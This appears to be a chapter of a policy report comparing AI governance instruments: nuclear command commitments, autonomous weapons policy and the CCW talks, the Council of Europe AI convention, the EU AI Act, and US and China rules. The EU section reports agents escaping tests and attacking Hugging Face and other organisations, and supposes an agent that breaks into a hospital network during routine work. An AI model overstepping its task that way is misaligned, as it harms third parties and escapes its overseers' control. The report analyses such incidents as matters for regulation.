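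Sethi and Samudra concluded that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That may be too broad. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts, and because the conference worked by consensus, one objection could be enough to remove it. But the votes on Mexico's resolution show that Russia was not alone in disliking such texts.

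Even if the passage had stayed in the draft, it would not have been adopted, because the conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document. This was largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) note in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft would also have scheduled discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next conference, in 2031. Other governments could have used those discussions to ask Russia what a "decisive role" means, or to ask the United States who has to be in the loop.

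### Why governments resist binding text

In comments to the UN in 2024, Russia opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, on the grounds that they have no clear definition in international law. It has also argued that talks on AI governance frameworks are premature without a common understanding. The complaint about vagueness is fair, as the table shows, but states usually define a treaty's terms while negotiating it, so refusing to negotiate until the terms are defined makes it unlikely that they ever will be.

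Secrecy is a harder obstacle to overcome. States hide how their nuclear command systems work because an enemy who knew could try to blind or disable them, and AI may make cyberattacks on these systems more effective. In its 2026 report, quoted in *Messages from Moscow*, Russia denied that more transparency is "a definitive or fail-safe way to reduce strategic risks" and warned that it could do the opposite. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily describe who controls them.

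A treaty could prohibit certain uses of AI while leaving the systems secret, but its parties would then have to trust each other to comply. Inspectors who could confirm that a human check existed would probably also learn where it was and how long it took, which an attacker would want to know.

Some opposition has come from states without nuclear weapons. The first draft of a US-led political declaration on military AI, published in 2023, included the working paper's sentence on human control, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues traced the omission to officials from non-nuclear states, who feared that insisting on a human decision might make nuclear use look legitimate as long as a human ordered it.

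### Proposals to go further

On 16 July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, met in Rome and adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war. They called for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would have to define "reckless", because governments don't consider their own plans reckless.

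The Rome appeal also calls on governments to conduct fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear forces for ways that AI could cause unauthorised use or let someone manipulate them. These reviews need no foreign inspectors. The United States carried one out in 2022. The European Leadership Network considered the treaty worth pursuing but slow. In the meantime, it suggested, states could exchange their national principles on human control and give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. It also wanted states to repeat fail-safe reviews as the technology changes.

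Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, proposed that the major nuclear powers formally commit, jointly or ideally in a binding agreement, to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Military officials would report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check them. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on the subject at their September summit.

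Other proposals concern system design. In 2024 the Arms Control Association recommended that states keep early-warning systems separate from those that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would preserve a role like Petrov's. A state could also adopt this rule by itself, without telling anyone how its sensors work.

Su and colleagues thought a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic and looked for smaller steps. They recommended that nuclear-armed states:

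- identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and at which points of nuclear command;
- publish national declarations on how they integrate AI, which the UN Security Council could endorse;
- set up hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan;
- ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems, including platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms.

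They presented the ban as an example of a goal that states could easily achieve soon, because nobody is thought to operate such a weapon yet. That seems optimistic, since by their own account Russia is allegedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself, and many states would hesitate to restrict every aircraft or missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. The ban also wouldn't cover the AI-prepared launch, because a person ordered it.

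### What a treaty would add, and what it would leave

Even if no government had made a statement, leaders would probably still decide on nuclear use themselves, because they want to. But the statements created a common reference point, which rivals reached faster than they could have ratified a treaty. They also gave legislators and other governments a promise to hold the nuclear powers to when those powers automate the steps before a decision.

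The lack of a treaty has mattered less for the final launch decision than for the steps leading up to it. A treaty that copied the Lima wording would make the commitment legally binding and require notice of withdrawal, and Israel and North Korea could choose to join. But it would still permit a launch in which software had handled every step from the warning to the list of options. A treaty that also required people to check warnings would close much of that gap, at least on paper. Once that treaty was in force, its parties could drop their current statements with little loss.

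Even under a treaty, governments could not drop the orders and procedures behind their national statements on human control of nuclear launch. Nuclear command differs from state to state, so each government would still have to decide which officers examine a warning, what data they see besides the AI's conclusion, and whether they may delay a report to the leader. It would also have to train those officers to disagree with an AI that is usually right.

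## Autonomous weapons: national policies beside stalled treaty talks

A promise to keep humans in control is harder to keep for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. A president who keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons gives up almost nothing, but a drone that must wait for its operator's approval may be useless once the enemy jams the radio link. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let weapons choose their own targets. The United States has had a published policy on such weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, they agreed to work for two more years on a text that may not be binding.

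### What the American directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the policy, Directive 3000.09 (DefenseScoop, 2026). A later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

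Suppose an officer picks out a tank column and sends a drone to destroy it. The drone counts as semi-autonomous even if it tracks the tanks and times its own attack, because she chose the column. If she sends it to search a valley for an hour and destroy any tank of a certain model, it counts as autonomous, because she chose only a general class of targets. Three senior officials must approve a drone built for this second task before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military can use it.

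Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For the valley drone, the reviewers would check that it attacks only within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and that it stops or asks an operator if it cannot. They would also look for realistic tests, trained operators who can switch the drone off, and a legal review. The officer's choice of valley, hour and tank model might be enough human judgement to pass, since nobody has to approve the individual strike.

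The directive is therefore not a ban, although Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found that many people believe it is, including some in the Pentagon. Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator can intervene;
- similar weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, an exemption that the 2023 version added;
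- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA's drones.

### How well the policy works at home

Outsiders can hardly tell whether the senior review does anything. Lawfare quoted a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In 2023 Breaking Defense cited a statement that no weapon had been required to, either because none had met the conditions or because any that did had received a waiver. Breaking Defense added that more recent Pentagon statements were ambiguous. Congress has since addressed part of this problem. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence secretary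 must now tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including its reason and duration.

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, which is behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in October 2026 that 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were incomplete. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

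The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that a national policy can stay in force for years while the people it governs follow only part of it.

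### A policy under revision

The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2025, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2023 rules in March 2026. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, though it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

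A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by two other senators, would write requirements for the review of autonomous weapons into federal law, leaving less of the matter to the Pentagon (Coons and Reed, 2026).

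Other parts of American policy have already changed. In April 2026 the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the new doctrine, the military expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. Future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the document. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

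In September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, due to be partly operational by October 2027. Its planners want it to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If it succeeds, senior reviews will have to cover many more weapons, unless the revised directive exempts them.

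### The declaration among willing states

The United States also promoted its approach abroad, presenting a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and a final version that November. Endorsers make a political commitment to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycle, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

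Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. It is broader than the directive because it covers all military AI, including software that only advises commanders. It is also much less precise, and doesn't specify which officials must approve a weapon. It creates no body to check whether states keep their promises. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 does not mention the declaration. If the United States stopped following it, the other endorsers might not notice for some time.

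### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols each cover a type of weapon, such as mines or incendiary weapons. The parties banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before armies had put them into general use. The convention can therefore produce an early ban, but only by consensus.

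The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and later set up a group of governmental experts. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group agreed in 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The text went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

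Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reported, citing the Associated Press. After overnight talks, the conference instead agreed early on 21 November to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

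Reports agree that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules but differ on who was responsible for the outcome. The Guardian, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reported that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, while the United States did not support binding ones. The Associated Press reported that campaigners blamed both countries, among other military powers, for resisting stronger language. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it with "develop". Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone, so the outcome does not show whether the other would have given way.

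The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that in an October resolution of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to Anews. An instrument can be non-binding, so not all 163 necessarily want a treaty. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states supported a new treaty, which is probably the better measure of how many want binding rules.

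Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are defensible, because the parties had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but those who oppose a binding one can object again in 2028.

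### Who decides what human control means

Supporters of a treaty say that national policies let each state define human control, and the American record supports this. The directive has never defined "appropriate levels" of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it also does not specify who decides what is appropriate, and that the 2023 version replaced the mandatory "shall" with "will". The April doctrine goes further, predicting that humans will monitor decisions they used to make.

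The American government gave the expert group a reasonable answer in 2018. It said the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and its surroundings, so no single level suits every case. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a gun that fires automatically at missiles over open sea endangers few civilians. A drone that hunts for people in a city could endanger many more. But if the right level varies, outsiders need to know how a government decides in each case, and the United States has said little about how it applies its review.

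Russia and others object that "meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning, an argument Russia has also made about nuclear command. Autonomous weapons are themselves hard to define, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement a critical gap. Yet the Pentagon directive's definition is close to the one Human Rights Watch uses, since both concern weapons that select and engage targets without further human input.

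A treaty could leave out the disputed phrase and set specific limits instead. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, including by limiting how long they may operate, over what area and against which targets. Governments could still disagree about whether an hour is too long for the valley drone, but they would all understand the limit.

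### Whether existing law and national review are enough

Opponents of a treaty also argue that existing law is sufficient. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that joined the protocol to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States never joined, but the directive requires legal reviews anyway.

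The valley drone is a case where this law becomes uncertain. When the officer launches it, she knows of no civilians nearby. Forty minutes later it finds a tank beside a busy market. She had to weigh the expected harm to civilians before anyone could know where the tank would be. A lawyer could argue that an hour was too long to leave the drone alone, or that her judgement was sound at the time. Existing law sets no limit on how long a drone can be left alone, and the ICRC has warned that these weapons' effects are hard to predict, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

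National review could settle such questions in advance, but there is little evidence that it does. The American system is among the most detailed published by any state, yet after more than a decade outsiders cannot name a weapon that it stopped or changed. Weapons may have been quietly redesigned to avoid the review, or officials may have rejected proposals in secret, and neither would leave a public trace. National review may be enough for the United States, but other governments have to take that on trust, and many states are not known to have a formal review procedure at all.

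### Did national policies help the talks or displace a treaty?

Some scholars and campaigners suspect that soft commitments displace treaties, because governments can point to a policy or declaration and say they have already acted. The history of autonomous weapons offers some support for this view. The Arms Control Association observed that the directive's undefined phrase has let senior American officials insist they are not building "killer robots". In December 2021 the United States rejected a binding instrument at the CCW and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. It then launched its political declaration in February 2023, the same month that Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a treaty. This looks like the rivalry between instruments that Shaffer and Pollack described.

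But the timing is not proof that the declaration reduced support for a treaty. Austria endorsed the declaration and was still one of the seven states that proposed binding negotiations in November 2026. More than 100 governments still wanted a treaty three years after the declaration appeared. Russia, which did not endorse it, opposed binding rules at least as firmly as the United States did. If soft commitments had been the main obstacle, states that made them should have lost interest in a treaty, and states that refused to make them should have had no special reason to resist one.

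Military advantage explains the opposition better. Trump complains in his memorandum that competitors deploy autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, and the April doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason to consider full autonomy. A government that thinks this way would probably resist a treaty even without a national policy. The directive and the declaration gave American diplomats a better argument against a treaty, but were probably not the reason they opposed one.

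The national policies may also have helped the talks a little. The directive appeared a year before the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and it gave them a working definition. Its requirement that weapons finish their attacks within a set time and area resembles the limits the ICRC proposes. The extent of this influence is unclear, because the experts might have arrived at similar ideas anyway.

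The new mandate requires the group to recommend a legal form, which brings the same choice into the talks. Opponents of a treaty therefore no longer need to promote a rival text elsewhere. They can accept demanding language but insist that it stay voluntary, or accept a binding protocol but weaken its contents. Raustiala's distinction between an agreement's legal force and its depth will matter because campaigners could secure a binding protocol that requires little.

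### What each instrument adds

Without a treaty, no specific rule stops a state from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own, as long as the state believes it can use the weapon lawfully. A binding protocol would require its parties to apply a common minimum standard to their own forces. It might reassure rivals only slightly, because the same drone can wait for human approval or attack without it, depending on its software. An inspector who examined the drone could not be sure how it would behave a day later. Investigators might have to rely on records and wreckage after an attack.

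Treaty supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the CCW. After CCW states agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada and other states negotiated a complete ban outside it in little more than a year. The ban has more than 150 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left, citing the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strong and quick to negotiate, but it would probably not bind the armies that are investing most in them.

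Without the directive, American autonomous weapons would still go through the ordinary legal and technical checks. But the Pentagon would lose the additional approval by senior officials, the rules for retesting a weapon when its software or targets change, and a definition that Congress can use to ask questions. How much this would matter depends on how seriously officials take the review. Dropping the political declaration would probably matter less, because it repeats much of what the United States already required of itself, though it may have prompted some other endorsers to write policies they lacked.

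Even a strong protocol would not make the directive redundant. The United States would still have to decide who tests a weapon, who may approve it and when a software update requires a new review. If the protocol covered only weapons that attack without human approval, it would not apply to an AI system that proposes targets to an officer who accepts each one within seconds. Only national policy and the general law of war would determine how carefully the officer must check each target.

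## Europe: a binding AI treaty beside detailed AI law

Governments have not yet agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons, but they have finished one about AI in general. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and it is usually called the first binding international AI treaty. The European Union (EU) had adopted its own AI Act three months earlier. The Act is long and detailed, and officials can already use it to fine companies that build frontier models. The convention is short and general, and it is not yet in force.

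The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU is a separate body whose 27 members all also belong to the Council of Europe.

The AI Act can fairly be counted as domestic law, even though the EU is not a state and its powers come from treaties between its members. The European Parliament and a large enough majority of member governments can pass such a law over the objections of the rest. The Act binds companies directly, regulators and courts enforce it, and it places no obligations on the US or Chinese governments. The EU also joined the convention as a single party. The Act is harder to undo than an ordinary national law, though, because a French government that came to dislike it could not repeal it alone.

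### What the convention requires

The convention aims to keep the development and use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It is therefore more a human rights treaty than a safety treaty, although an AI system that caused a disaster would also threaten people's rights.

The treaty's firmest duties concern public bodies and the companies that act for them. If a city uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit, for example, the state must have measures in place to assess and document the risks to applicants' rights and, where appropriate, to test the system before its first use. A rejected applicant must be able to learn enough to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to.

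Each party must "address" the risks that other private companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it can change the declaration at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

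Early drafts of the treaty covered public and private actors alike, but negotiators removed this equal coverage in July 2023. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the United States wanted the change because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and American officials did not want a treaty to set rules before Congress did.

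The convention also has three exemptions that matter for frontier AI:

- National defence is entirely outside its scope.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

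Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss how to interpret it, make recommendations and help to settle disputes. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. It must also have an independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. But the convention contains no sanctions, does not give foreign inspectors a right of entry and does not refer disputes to a court. A party can leave on three months' notice and, unlike a state leaving the Biological Weapons Convention, need not explain why.

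### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The states include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified but is not a Council member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council members. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all four had ratified on 10 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

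The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Signing is easy, complying is harder") summarised an analysis by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, that may explain why the other signatories have not ratified the convention. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a good reputation as soon as they sign, but the institutions that could hold them to their commitments start work only after ratification. Some delay is routine, but governments may also worry that the conference's interpretations will gradually narrow their choices while competitors accept no such limits.

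The EU had less to worry about. Hoxtell reported that its negotiators knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, and that this guided their whole approach. The European Commission, the EU's executive, slowed the talks in 2022 while the Act was at a critical stage. The Commission, Germany, France and other member governments then accepted a vaguer text in the hope of attracting more countries. Campaign groups warned that this would reduce the treaty to a declaration of principles.

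For the EU, then, the convention is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it requires little the EU would not do anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention was similarly shallow for the United States after Nixon renounced biological weapons. The AI convention could be deeper for a country with little AI law of its own. But the EU and its partners accepted a shallower treaty to attract more members, and so far they have gained signatures but no further ratifications.

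### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Every company that offers one in the EU must document how the model works, for regulators and for businesses that build on it. The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

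The Act imposes further duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training exceeded the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

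The threshold is easy to state but only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with less computation. The Act allows for this: a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses less risk than expected, and the Commission can add models below it.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them against theft. They must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, including any that lead to a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds details, including a five-day deadline for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

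These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and restrict the model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The 7 per cent figure in some reports applies to other breaches of the Act, such as banned uses of AI.

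The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* described one set sent to developers about safety, security and independent testing, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to the German-language report *KI-Angriffe* ("AI attacks").

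It is less certain whether the Office can check the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Several research and advocacy groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. For example, a developer that understated its training compute to stay below the threshold could avoid the stricter rules until someone found out. The groups therefore asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such figures.

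### A law the EU could postpone by itself

Another part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Its rules were due to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

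The EU ratified the convention in May, promising to apply it to companies through the AI Act, but by August it had postponed some of the Act's main protections. The convention would probably not have prevented this even if it had been in force, because it sets no dates and lets each party decide which measures are appropriate. The EU could postpone the protections without any other government's agreement, whereas every party would have to accept an amendment to the convention.

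Still, the delay took more effort than dropping a promise made in a speech. The Commission had to propose it, and the Parliament and member governments had to approve it, so companies and campaigners had months to argue about it in public. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged.

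### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a company in Toronto sells a frontier model in the EU. A customer uses an agent built on the model for routine software work. The agent breaks into a Lyon hospital's network, and doctors lose access to patient records for two days.

The convention requires almost nothing in this case because it is not in force. If it were in force and Canada had ratified it, Canada would need measures to address the risks its AI companies create. Patients whose rights were violated would have to have access to an effective remedy, and Canada and the EU would have to share relevant information as appropriate. The EU could raise the attack at the Conference of the Parties. But the convention sets no deadline for the company to report the attack and gives European officials no right to examine the model.

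The Act applies directly to the company, as it does to anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The company should already have assessed whether its model might carry out cyberattacks. After the attack, it must report to the AI Office, which can demand its test results and run its own evaluation. If the Office finds that the company skipped the tests, it can order changes, pull the model from the market and impose a fine. But the attack alone would not prove a breach. A company that had taken the risk seriously and reported promptly might owe no fine, and the hospital would have to seek compensation under other laws.

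Now suppose the agent ran on a newer, unreleased model that only the company's engineers in Toronto used. The convention's research exemption might not apply, since an attack on a hospital affects people's rights, but the resulting duty would fall on Canada, and the EU could do little more than complain. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Commission could not withdraw this model because it was never sold in Europe. French prosecutors could still investigate the intrusion as a crime.

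Incidents in 2026 may test this limit. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, which might not begin until January 2027. They said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was studying the replies.

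If that argument succeeds, a company that sells one model in Europe might have to answer to the Commission for how it tests its other models elsewhere. The Commission would still have no authority over a developer with no European customers. It would also have none over a foreign army that ran the same model, because both the convention and the Act exclude military uses.

### How far the law reaches beyond Europe

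The strength of the Brussels effect on a foreign company depends on how much its European business is worth. Suppose a developer has €20 billion in annual sales worldwide, €4 billion of it in the EU. A maximum fine would cost it €600 million once, but exclusion from the EU market would cost it €4 billion in sales every year. Exclusion is therefore the stronger threat, and the company will comply as long as compliance costs less than its European business is worth.

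Some European rules are also more likely than others to affect users elsewhere. A company can easily label AI-generated images for European users only. But if it tests a model for dangerous abilities and fixes the problems it finds, customers everywhere get the safer model, unless the company keeps a separate version for Europe.

Some evidence suggests that foreign developers take the Act seriously. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine either company at the time. It sent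 requests to Chinese companies as well as American ones, which gives the Act a reach that no AI treaty in force has.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. Meta refused to sign the code, and X signed only its chapter on safety and security. A year after the duty to summarise training data took effect, more than 30 companies had not met it to the Commission's satisfaction. The duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks had also been in effect for a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a legal requirement without enforcement did not prevent the attack. It is unclear how much the companies that signed changed their practices. Anthropic and OpenAI already tested their models for dangerous abilities, and might have signed because the code required little more.

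American pressure could weaken enforcement too. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. If the Commission expects a fine to bring new tariffs, it may settle for a warning instead. Under some proposals, middle powers would pool their market access to make such pressure harder to apply.

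The Act probably affects how foreign companies document and report on the models they sell in Europe, but it seems unlikely to have much effect on what they build. The first decisions against a large developer will provide much better evidence than we have now.

### If Europe had only one of them

The AI Act came before the convention, and no treaty required it. If the convention disappeared, developers selling models in the EU would have the same duties and the Commission the same powers. The losses would be mainly outside the EU and in the future. Signatories such as Ukraine and Japan would no longer be moving toward a common minimum standard for how governments use AI, and citizens of countries with weak protections would lose a possible claim to remedies and independent oversight. Even in force, the convention would do little to reassure rivals about frontier AI, because it does not provide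 for inspections and China has not signed it.

The convention is far from a replacement for the Act. If the EU repealed the Act and relied on the convention, it would lose the compute threshold, the incident reports, the evaluations and the fines. It would have to put something in their place, because it has promised in a declaration to apply the convention's principles to companies. But a much weaker law could satisfy that requirement, and the EU could also amend the declaration.

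The EU's own institutions do not think the Act makes a treaty unnecessary. The European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that called, among other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact. Virkkunen's reason was that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The Commission can keep an unsafe model out of the European market, but it cannot make the United States or China supervise models that their companies do not sell in Europe.

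## The United States and China in 2026: domestic commitments and a two-state channel

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so these two governments could do more than the European Union to limit what these companies develop. No treaty in force limits frontier AI in either country, and each relies on its own rules. In 2026 their presidents met three times and agreed to set up a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

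### American rules without a federal statute

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was still a draft in June, when *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) described it. President Trump issued his order on voluntary reviews the same month. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept its framework secret, which annoyed smaller developers. This secrecy also limits how much the framework can reassure foreign governments.

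The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send summaries of the risks from internally used models to the state's emergency office.

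The law lets the state fine a company that breaks its own plan, but it doesn't let the state stop the company from releasing a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU can impose on a large developer. But anyone, including officials in Beijing, can read the published plans.

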